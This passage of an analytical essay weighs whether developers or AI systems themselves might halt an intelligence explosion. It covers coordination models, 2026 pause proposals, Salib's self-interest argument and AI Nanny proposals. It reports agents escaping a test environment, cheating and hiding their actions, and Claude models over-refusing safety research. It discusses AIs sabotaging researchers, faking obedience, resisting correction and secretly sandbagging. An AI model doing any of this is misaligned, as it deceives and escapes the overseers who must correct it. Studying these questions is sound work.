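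In the model, teams that know each other's capabilities often take more risks, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Inspectors who checked only precautions could help teams keep an agreement, but they might make the race worse if they also revealed that a rival had nearly caught up.

The model omits an important option, not building the AI at all, so some team always wins. It can therefore explain why developers who fear a disaster keep going, but it can't be used to estimate the chance that all of them stop.

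### Five developers who would each rather stop

Suppose five developers could build the next system, and each has a 90 percent chance of holding back, whatever the others do. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent. That leaves about a 41 percent chance that at least one goes ahead, even though each is very reluctant.

For a 90 percent chance that all five hold back, each would have to be about 98 percent likely to do so. The chance that all hold back falls as the number of developers grows. With twenty developers, each 90 percent likely to hold back, it is only 12 percent. It also falls if they have to decide afresh every year. If the original five were each 90 percent likely to hold back each year, the chance that all of them would do so for five years in a row would be 7 percent.

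But real developers don't decide independently. They read the same news, buy from the same suppliers and may be subject to the same laws.

| What links the five decisions | Chance that all five hold back |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 percent |
| A common alarm: there is an 80 percent chance of an accident that persuades all five, and without it each is as likely to go ahead as not | 81 percent |
| A shared supplier: all five need chips from one company, which has a 90 percent chance of refusing | 90 percent |
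| A treaty: inspections make each developer 98 percent likely to comply | 90 percent |

With the common alarm or the shared supplier, each developer is still 90 percent likely to hold back, so the improvement comes entirely from the link between their decisions. A treaty instead makes each developer more willing to hold back, because it makes cheating riskier and gives them less reason to fear that others are cheating.

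Links between developers can also make failure worse. Five independent developers would all go ahead in only one case out of 100,000, but if they all depend on one supplier, they would all go ahead in one case out of ten. Rivalry also links developers. If every developer would restart as soon as one did, the chance that all five hold back would still be 59 percent, but any failure would set off a race among all five. Without that rivalry, most failures would involve only one developer going ahead.

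### Asilomar, cloning and nuclear weapons

People have held back from powerful technologies before, with mixed results. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the experiments might create a dangerous microbe. Laboratories complied, and in February 1975 scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed to replace the halt with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

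The halt held partly because it was short and few laboratories could do the work. Many of them also depended on the same public funders, whose role was like that of the shared supplier in the table. Little money was at stake, since the biotechnology industry hardly existed yet, and the biologists intended to continue the research once they had agreed on how to do it safely.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, and dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people. No one has confirmed the birth of a cloned human since. Few people want a cloned child, cloning would be dangerous for the child, and a country that refuses to clone people doesn't fall behind its rivals. One willing scientist was enough to break the related taboo against editing the genes of embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced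 that he had helped to create gene-edited twins, and a court later sent him to prison.

Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison, because governments expected a decisive advantage from them. The United States built the first atomic bomb largely because it feared Germany would build one first. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left it on grounds of conscience.

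Governments did better at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to make, the plants that make them are hard to hide, and international inspectors check those plants. Many countries also rely on an ally's weapons instead of building their own. These factors have slowed the spread but haven't stopped it. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

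AI developers have motives like those of the bomb's builders, and they stand to make far more money. The physical inputs are more like those of the later nuclear programmes, since advanced AI needs rare equipment and large sites. Asilomar is a promising model for a pause of a few months while developers agree on rules. But none of these cases involved the great powers permanently giving up a technology they all badly wanted.

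### From the 2023 letter to the alarm of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

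The institute's next major statement, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. In a poll of American adults that the institute published with the statement, about two-thirds said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent favoured fast, unregulated development. Although the institute is not neutral and respondents may not care enough about the issue to change their vote, few Americans seem to want a race to build superhuman AI.

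By July 2026 many people inside the companies were worried too. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warned that automated research could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, but did not ask their employers to slow down.

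That summer a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin) reports that the agents had organised themselves to break out of a closed test environment, cheat on their tasks and hide what they were doing. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to this incident and to the growing speed of AI research in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with equally bad goals could take over the entire internet.

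*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the rival companies agreed within nine hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI accepted the need to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. The Hugging Face attack had alarmed them all, at least judging by their public statements.

But they had endorsed a slowdown, which is much less than a halt. Amodei explicitly ruled out stopping training or technical progress. He thinks the 2023 letter made little sense because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he called stopping or pausing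 AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

These leaders want to build the next system, but more slowly, so they are not disinclined in Chalmers's sense. Martin, a former US Treasury official, sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that somebody will eventually build any technology that is possible. A person who believes this can regret an intelligence explosion but see no point in refusing to contribute to it.

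### Whether the leaders mean it

Some critics doubt even this limited reluctance. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the race to slow down. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, whether or not Amodei's concern is genuine. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their appeal was an attempt to write rules that suited them, or an election-season stunt.

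In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that many of these leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

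This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but weaker evidence that anyone will stop developing AI. In the same survey, 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority, which is compatible with continuing development. Many people also work on AI because they fear what would happen if someone less careful built it first.

The sacrifices companies make are a better test. Altman postponed OpenAI's public share sale, saying the company had too much safety work to do. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that later in September OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

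Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises, and it has begun to do so. It has also committed to waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on better models.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that the waiting period would delay an explosion by only 84 days, assuming it took six more generations to get out of control and no progress happened during the waits. Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait on every company, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. Over the same six generations, waits of that length would add 12 to 18 months.

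| Wait after each new model | Total over 6 generations | Total over 49 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 1.9 years |
| 60 days | 1 year | 8 years |
| 90 days | 1.5 years | 12 years |

The last column uses the earlier example in which AI++ arrives after 49 improvements of 10 percent each. These totals are upper limits, because people and older models can keep working during a wait. The rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements. A waiting period sets a minimum generation time but doesn't prevent any generation, so it can slow an explosion but not stop it.

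It is too early to tell whether the companies have slowed down. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before, but this finding mostly covers the months before Amodei's essay.

### Whether one company should stop alone

Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should delay as long as it can, whatever its rivals do. Supporters of this view call it SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Scott Alexander has argued against making it the main strategy, although he supports a worldwide pause.

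Alexander wants to keep available a plan in which safety-minded companies would build powerful AI as early as they could, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals were about to catch up. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that in practice this is the same as the openly nationalist plan of racing to beat foreign rivals. In both, people who consider themselves the good side conclude that they should go faster. The West Point cadets reasoned in much the same way about countries.

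In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the burden of proof lies on anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a unilateral pause that would require a company to give up less. The company would stop its research on more capable models, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume the research if its rivals did not pause too. It could define the pause in terms of its own teams, which is much easier than finding a definition that fits every company.

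But the company would have to decide whether its rivals had really followed. Irving notes that the evidence would be ambiguous and that companies don't usually act on ambiguous evidence. He concludes that a promise to pause if others do may be no easier to obtain than an unconditional pause.

In the example of five developers, if one company were certain to hold back and the other four were no more likely to do so than before, the chance that all five hold back would rise only from 59 to 66 percent. If its decision also made each of the others 95 percent likely to hold back, the chance would be 81 percent. Most of the benefit of one company's pause therefore depends on whether its rivals respond by joining it or by trying to get ahead.

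Martin describes the companies as in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without assurance that the others won't take advantage. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, assurance would not be enough, because each company would do best by racing even if it knew that all the others had stopped. Only a penalty could hold it back. But if the leaders meant what they said in September, each would rather slow down as long as the others do, and reliable inspection could be enough. A government that wants to be safe in either case would need both inspection and penalties.

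### What governments propose

Lawmakers have proposed much stronger measures than the companies have. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

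Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes a summary of Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own goals or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves. The agency would license the training of models and place independent auditors inside every leading laboratory. Employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties.

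Much would depend on how the law defined self-improvement. As Amodei points out, companies have used AI for years to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters training data. In the most extreme form, a model would build its successor with no human involvement. A ban on everything between these would end much of what the leading companies do now. If the law banned only AI building its successor without people, a company could comply by keeping a few people involved, and the explosion might proceed almost as fast.

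| Proposal | What it would restrict | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter of 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Statement of 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists agree it would be safe and the public supports it |
| Khanna's bill | AI that improves itself | Until safeguards exist and an agency approves |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a new model to improve its successors | 60 to 90 days per model at first |
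| Sanders's bill | Superintelligence | Permanently |

Only the Sanders bill is meant to stop an explosion permanently. The other proposals would delay or slow it, so even if they succeeded completely, they would not defeat Chalmers's argument unless the conditions for lifting the restrictions were never met.

The US government has so far chosen a much weaker measure. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu describes it as self-regulation. It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but doesn't require anyone to slow down. Sacks had already publicly made the West Point argument that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up.

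Other governments and the United Nations want more. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that heads of major AI companies asked the UN to set controls. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers have made it safe. Brakel repeated that demand in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026), after a group of heads of state called for control of the most advanced models. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) made a similar appeal on behalf of experts in AI governance. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), Aguirre welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing but asked for practical solutions, which were still missing.

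Any agreement would have to include China, where Berkowitz saw no comparable movement to slow down. Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. An eight-month lead would allow eight months of delay in total, not eight months for each new model.

He therefore wants to keep export controls on chips to preserve the lead, while seeking an agreement with China. These aims may conflict, because China may well regard the controls as hostile, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, more enmity makes every team less careful. There has been some cooperation. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

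### Whether anyone could enforce a ban

The concentrated supply of chips is the best reason to think governments could enforce a ban. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips. A few governments acting together could cut off the supply. The existing stock would then wear out, since AI chips may last only three to seven years.

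The largest data centres are also hard to hide, because they use as much electricity as a city and satellites can photograph them. Inspectors would have far fewer sites to watch than if AI ran mainly on home computers. Thousands of employees would know about any large violation, and the July statement suggests that it would worry many of them.

However, controlling chips and buildings would not be enough to prevent a software intelligence explosion, which could happen in existing data centres. Somebody would also have to check what the chips were doing. Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware that would make such checks possible, and the 1,386 employees wrote that the world still lacks the technical tools for them.

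Better algorithms would make enforcement harder every year by reducing the computing power needed to train a given system. The table uses the low, central and high estimates from the essay in Epoch AI's newsletter. It assumes that training a system today takes a gigawatt site and that inspectors can reliably find any site above 10 megawatts.

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Power needed after one year | After two years | Time until a 10-megawatt site is enough |
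|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 500 megawatts | 250 megawatts | 6.6 years |
| Tenfold | 100 megawatts | 10 megawatts | 2 years |
| Fiftyfold | 20 megawatts | 0.4 megawatts | 1.2 years |

More efficient chips would shorten these times further, so a ban with a fixed threshold might last only a few years. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to inspect many more sites, including some that have nothing to do with AI.

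The table probably exaggerates the problem. Efficiency has improved this quickly because companies spend enormous sums on research and experiments, and a ban would reduce that spending. Some of the gains come from distillation, and a secret project might not have a larger model to copy. It would also struggle to hire openly or buy chips. But these difficulties only mean that a ban could last longer. Chalmers still seems right to doubt that AI development can be prevented indefinitely, unless governments are willing to keep tightening control over computing for as long as people know how to build AI.

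A temporary ban looks much more achievable than a permanent one, particularly if another serious incident alarms the American and Chinese governments at the same time, but it would only delay an intelligence explosion.

### Forecasts that leave this obstacle out

Many forecasts of an intelligence explosion don't include the chance that people will intervene. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts for 2027 apply only if nobody deliberately slows development much. The growth models of Davidson and Houlden and of Tadepalli have no variable for a decision to stop. These models estimate what would happen if developers used their abilities, which is the part of Chalmers's argument that comes before any defeater.

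A reader who wants the overall probability of superhuman AI has to account separately for the chance that people slow its development. If a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of superhuman AI by some date without a slowdown, and there is a 20 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it by then, the overall chance is 48 percent. For a date two years away, even a short pause could be long enough. For a date 50 years away, the slowdown would have to last for decades, which is much less likely.

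## Judging whether AI systems will build their successors

Once AI does most of the design work, an intelligence explosion also depends on whether AI systems are willing to build the next generation. Chalmers suggests they might not be, either because people design AI+ systems to be disinclined to create successors or because the systems are intelligent enough to realise that doing so is not in their interests.

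In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, develops the argument from self-interest. He thinks that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because a more capable AI would threaten them in the same way it threatens people. He uses words like "want" and "fear" as metaphors, since his argument requires only that a system which plans well in pursuit of a goal will act as if it had feelings.

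### The danger from a more capable successor

Salib starts from three standard reasons to worry about powerful AI. A highly capable system can have any goal, good or bad. Almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. And nobody knows how to ensure that its goals match its makers' goals, which is called the alignment problem. All three reasons still apply if an AI builds the system.

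In Salib's example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The steel collector begins to take apart the paperclip maker's hardware. When the paperclip maker tries to intervene, the steel collector destroys it.

Giving the successor the same goal may not help. If a system's goal is to maximise the paperclips it makes itself, a successor with an exact copy of that goal would compete with it for metal. Training also often produces a different goal from the one it rewards. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce and each chest used up a key. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although the spare keys were useless.

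In the same way, an AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to care about bending metal. If it trained a successor with the same reward, the successor might find casting more efficient and come to care about that instead. The first AI couldn't easily copy its real goals into the successor, because they are spread over billions of parameters that it doesn't know how to read.

An AI's successor might have a different goal. How much this risk should deter the AI from building one depends on what it could achieve alone. Suppose the AI expects to achieve some fraction of its goal alone, while a successor would achieve all of it if it had the same goal and none of it otherwise. Building the successor is then worthwhile if the chance that it has the same goal is higher than that fraction.

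| The AI's situation | Share of its goal it expects to achieve alone | Chance of shared goals needed to justify a successor |
|---|---|---|
| It is secure and already does well | 80 percent | More than 80 percent |
| It is secure but can do little | 10 percent | More than 10 percent |
| Its developer will soon replace it | 1 percent | More than 1 percent |

Salib's argument is strong for an AI in the first row but weak for one in the last. Current AI systems are closer to the last row because companies replace their models within months. Salib mentions replacement as an extra reason for AI systems to obstruct human research on better models, but a system that expects to be replaced also has little to lose by building its own successor.

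### Whether the successor is the same AI

The example involves two separate systems, but an AI could also improve itself by changing its own code or training on new data. It might then regard the improved system as itself.

Salib replies that this makes no difference to the danger. If the changed system no longer pursues the original's goals, the original has failed by its own standards, whether or not the two count as the same AI. A commenter on the forum version of his paper suggested that an AI could make small changes, check each one and restore a backup if something went wrong. Salib answered that a system whose goals had changed wouldn't want to go back. That is a good objection if the changed system controls the backup, but a weaker one if the AI keeps an unchanged copy of itself in charge and tests the new version in isolation. Even then, the new version might be clever enough to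 pass the tests despite having different goals.

Identity matters if an AI's goals refer to itself. An AI that cares only about the metal it bends itself gains nothing from even a perfectly loyal successor, unless it counts the successor's work as its own. Salib thinks such goals are the likely default, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. But his example of the keys shows that training can produce goals that differ from the reward, which makes this less certain. Even if a model's goals do refer to itself, "itself" could mean one running copy, all copies of the model, or every model the company releases under the same name. A model that thought of itself in the last way would have no reason to fear its successor as something separate from itself.

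### Whether an AI could pass on its goals

An AI that could reliably give its successor its own goals would have no reason to avoid building one. Salib thinks passing on its goals is about as hard for an AI as alignment is for people, since both would have to understand what a neural network has learned.

The same commenters pointed out that an AI could avoid the problem by running on faster chips, using better tools, or making temporary copies of itself and deleting them after each task. Salib agreed that some changes carry less risk, but expected them to produce smaller gains. He also warned that a very large increase in speed could change a system's priorities, and that millions of identical copies might behave as a group in ways that none of them intended.

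These low-risk changes could still matter a great deal. Better code for running a model lets the same chips run more AI researchers without changing what the model has learned. In Tadepalli's model, though, an explosion also requires AI to take over tasks it could not do before, which usually means training a new model. An AI that accepted only low-risk changes would therefore speed up research for a while but probably not cause an explosion, unless it could already do nearly all the tasks.

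The risk also seems to grow with the number of generations. If each generation has a 90 percent chance of passing on its goals, the chance that they survive 49 generations is about 0.6 percent. If each has a 99 percent chance, it is about 61 percent. But the first AI doesn't have to commit to all 49. If its successor shares its goals, the successor will also have a reason to stop when the next step looks too dangerous, and it will be better at judging the danger.

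Safe improvement may also be easiest for the AI systems that people least want to see improve. A simple goal, such as making paperclips, is probably easier to write down and check than a concern for everything people value, so Salib's obstacle might hold back a well-meaning AI for longer than one with a simple goal.

### The plateau that Salib predicted

Salib argues that whether an AI will build a more capable successor depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising the danger of such a successor, and aligning the successor with its own goals.

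| Situation when AI becomes able to improve itself | What Salib expects it to do |
|---|---|
| It does not recognise the danger and cannot align a successor | Improve itself until it recognises the danger, then pause |
| It recognises the danger but cannot align a successor | Pause until it can |
| It can already align a successor | Improve itself as far as possible |

Salib expects the situation in the second row because he thinks recognising the danger is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest. He argues that to improve AI deliberately, a system must know what goals are and how a more capable system might pursue them, which is nearly all it needs to see the danger. Aligning a successor is harder than improving AI because there are many more ways to build a capable AI than one that is both capable and aligned. He therefore predicted that progress would plateau at roughly human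 level, "at least if AIs have their way".

Salib posted the first version of the paper in May 2023. By his account, GPT-4 could already explain why a more capable AI might threaten a less capable one, but it wasn't very good at machine-learning research. AI now does a substantial part of the research at leading companies, and nobody has solved alignment. So far these two abilities have arrived in the order Salib expected, but the models have kept working on their successors and progress has sped up.

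This shows that an AI can understand the argument for refusing and still not refuse. It doesn't refute his prediction, because current models still lack some of the judgment research requires, and developers decide what their models work on.

### Goals that outlast a task

Current models may agree to build their successors because they have no lasting goals that a successor could threaten. An AI asked to speed up a training program might try hard to do so and have no aim left once the program runs faster, so the next model's goals would make no difference to it.

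Salib limits his argument to systems that plan in pursuit of their own goals. He accepts that people might improve AI with narrow tools that have no awareness of their own situation, and he calls this a serious danger. But the gap in his argument is wider, because a general-purpose system could understand its situation perfectly well and still care only about finishing the task it has been given. If developers can build AI+ that follows instructions in this way, the explosion requires only that the developers want it, almost regardless of what the AI wants.

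A commenter on *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* similarly argues that if AI systems become smart enough to improve themselves, their makers will have them do it. A refusal stops development only if it is consistent and the developer can't get around it. Developers can retrain the model, go back to an earlier version or buy help from another company. Even if a model refused 999 of every 1,000 requests at random, a developer could get each piece of work done in about 1,000 tries on average, which might cost very little.

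Salib's obstacle therefore arises only if an AI has goals that last beyond its tasks and differ from what its developers want, and can keep them from retraining or replacing it. Such a system could be dangerous to people even without further improvement.

### Reasons for an AI to improve itself

If AI systems have lasting goals, those goals might lead them to improve themselves. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that goal-seeking systems will tend to improve themselves unless somebody explicitly counteracts the tendency. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Making its algorithms more efficient or learning faster would improve its play for the rest of its existence, so almost nothing else it could do would be as useful.

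Most goals are easier to achieve with more ability, so an AI system usually has a reason to improve itself. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, concludes for the same reason that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will. But a system whose goal is to stay exactly as it is has no reason to improve, and one that has to finish a job in ten minutes may not have time.

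Omohundro recognises the danger that Salib describes. He says that a subtle change to a system's goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, from then on. He expects the system to respond by studying itself closely and making its goals explicit before it changes anything, while Salib expects it to stop modifying itself. They disagree mainly about whether an AI could understand itself well enough to make such changes safely.

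This looks harder now than it did in 2008, because nobody can yet read a neural network's goals from its parameters. An AI might avoid the problem by building a successor that is easier to understand, a possibility the supplement also raises. But it would still have to find out what its own goals were before it could write them into the new design.

Omohundro also doubts that designers could make an AI reluctant to improve itself, and calls attempts to prevent self-improvement "a hopeless task". An AI given a revulsion against changing its own code might build another system to do the work, or add a new layer of software and improve that instead.

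A rule against a particular act doesn't stop an AI from wanting the result, so the AI will look for another way to get it. An AI whose main goal was that no more capable system should exist would have no reason to build one by any route. But making an AI reluctant in this way requires solving part of the alignment problem, because people would have to give it this goal reliably and make the goal outweigh all its others.

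Competition might also favour systems that are willing to build their successors. If one model helps to build better models and another refuses, a company will use the one that helps, and the new models will probably resemble it. After several generations, most of the leading systems could be willing even if most of the early ones were not.

### Whether one willing system is enough

Chalmers imagines a defender of the singularity replying that this reluctance hardly matters, because a single AI+ that greatly values creating a more intelligent AI is enough. That system would build a successor with the same values, and the explosion would follow.

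Chalmers accepts that this may be right if the willing system is the first AI+. If others came first, they might be able to control it and block the path to AI++. The outcome then depends on whether the earlier systems want to restrain it and are able to, which he thinks is hard to predict.

To restrain the willing system, the earlier systems would have to detect it and cut off its chips or electricity, not just refuse to help it. They would have to keep doing so as people built more systems. A small head start may not be enough. If the earlier systems score 1.5 on the scale used before and have stopped improving, a newcomer that starts at 1.2 and gains 10 percent per generation will overtake them after three generations, so they would have to act before then.

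Salib thinks AI systems could cooperate better than people do in holding off on building more capable AI. They might show each other their code to prove what they intend to do, and identical copies could predict each other's choices. There might also be only a few systems to coordinate at first. He suggests they could even keep people from building more capable AI by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or producing false results that lead to dead ends.

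Sharing code would only help if the systems could understand what they were shown, which Salib admits may be a hard problem. If AI systems could read each other's goals well enough to trust each other, they could probably also check whether a successor shared their goals, and would then have much less reason to avoid building one. Identical copies don't need to read each other's code, so an agreement among copies of one model seems more plausible than one among rival models.

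### The AI Nanny

People could also build an AI to restrain the others. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes a system that is somewhat more intelligent than humans, perhaps by as much as humans surpass apes, and that has access to worldwide surveillance and controls many robots. It would prevent the development of dangerous technologies while people worked out how to create superintelligence safely.

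The AI researcher Ben Goertzel would give this "AI Nanny" strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence. It would also have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number he admits is somewhat arbitrary. On that timetable, it would delay an explosion for longer than the decades that Chalmers's third premise allows. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel presents the Nanny as one way Chalmers's motivational defeaters could arise. He also considers a version that would prevent a singularity forever.

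In his reply, Chalmers says the idea deserves serious consideration but worries that the Nanny would arrive too late, because building a safely restricted AI is much harder than building an equally intelligent ordinary one. He expects that by the time people finished a Nanny at one level of intelligence, an unrestricted system would exist one level higher, which would make the Nanny obsolete.

The strength of this objection depends on how much longer the Nanny takes to build and how quickly one generation of AI follows another. Suppose adding the restrictions takes an extra year, and each generation of unrestricted AI is 10 percent more capable than the last.

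| Generation time of unrestricted AI | Generations completed during the extra year | Capability of the best unrestricted AI, compared with the Nanny |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0 | The same |
| Six months | 2 | 1.2 times |
| One month | 12 | 3.1 times |

If each generation took two years, the Nanny would be ready before any rival got ahead. Even if a rival were 1.2 times as capable, the Nanny might still win, because it would have surveillance, robots and government support. Chalmers's objection is much stronger once an explosion is under way. A Nanny would therefore have to come early, or governments would have to slow everyone else down while they built it. Chalmers says a worldwide project with far more resources than any other might succeed, but he doubts countries could coordinate one, and warns that a single breakaway project could lead to disaster.

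Goertzel considered the risk that somebody would invent a technology smarter than the Nanny. He answered that the Nanny would watch over people as an intelligent person might supervise a room full of chimpanzees. Such supervision helps only after the Nanny is in charge, but Chalmers is worried about the period before that.

The Nanny's reluctance to improve itself would also have to last. Goertzel argues that Omohundro's drives come from competition between systems of similar power, and that the Nanny would have no such rivals. But Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to improve itself even without rivals. Goertzel's better answer is that the Nanny would have no reason to abandon its existing goals, as long as its designers had specified them correctly. According to the Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that building a Nanny safely would require solving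 most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly AI. If they are right, people who could build a safe Nanny would be close to being able to build a friendly AI, and would have little need for the Nanny.

### What current models do

Current models carry out AI research when their developers ask them to. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found looked like a lack of judgment rather than unwillingness.

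The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tested whether models secretly undermine AI safety research. Intelligibberish's *The AI Safety Paradox* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models as assistants in a safety laboratory. None deliberately undermined the research, but the Claude models often refused to help with it. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* describes a test of four later Claude models, including Mythos Preview. The institute gave them safety research tasks and a credible opportunity to undermine the work quietly, and none did so unprompted.

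The refusals are not evidence of the reluctance that Chalmers had in mind. Intelligibberish presents them as a side effect of safety training, and they would hold up safety research rather than research on making AI more capable. An AI that feared its successor would be more likely to sabotage capability research, which neither test covered.

In the clearest case of an AI deliberately underperforming on capability research, its developer made it do so. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with developing advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation, which referred to "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Users who triggered the limits got weaker answers without being told. Anthropic expected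 this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to *Anthropic accused of ‘secret sabotage’ as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities* (Goldman, 2026).

Many researchers objected, and within days Anthropic made the limits visible. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* explains that the company now passes such requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

The episode shows that a company can make a model less useful for building AI. But the limits applied only to outsiders, and Anthropic could keep using its best model for its own research, as one critic quoted by Goldman complained. The limits might slow Anthropic's rivals, but they would not stop Anthropic from building the next generation.

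The companies' published rules for their models also discourage the kind of refusal Salib predicts. Under OpenAI's Model Spec in 2025, models were not supposed to pursue goals of their own, including self-preservation, avoiding shutdown and acquiring computing power. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude allows it to refuse openly as a conscientious objector, but not to withhold effort secretly or resist retraining. When Claude helps develop other models, it is supposed to follow its principals' intentions and not try to preserve its own traits. These rules are meant to make AI a reliable assistant in building its successors, almost the opposite of the reluctance by design that Chalmers described.

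This is weak evidence about systems above the human level. Current models comply partly because developers train them to, and developers can correct a model that doesn't. An AI+ might be able to resist correction. If it had lasting goals of its own, it might also cooperate until it was strong enough to refuse, so its past obedience would not guarantee that it would obey later.

Secret refusal would also be hard to recognise. If an AI deliberately made slightly less progress than it could, researchers might conclude that ideas were getting harder to find and lower their estimate of the returns parameter r, mistaking a motivational defeater for a structural obstacle. Anthropic includes widespread underperformance on safety-relevant research among the risks it assesses.

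A more direct test would be to give a model the same research task twice, telling it once that the resulting system would share its goals and once that it would not. If the model consistently did worse work in the second case, that would be evidence for Salib's view. Equally good work would be harder to interpret, because the model might not care about its successor's goals, might not believe what it was told, or might have recognised the test.
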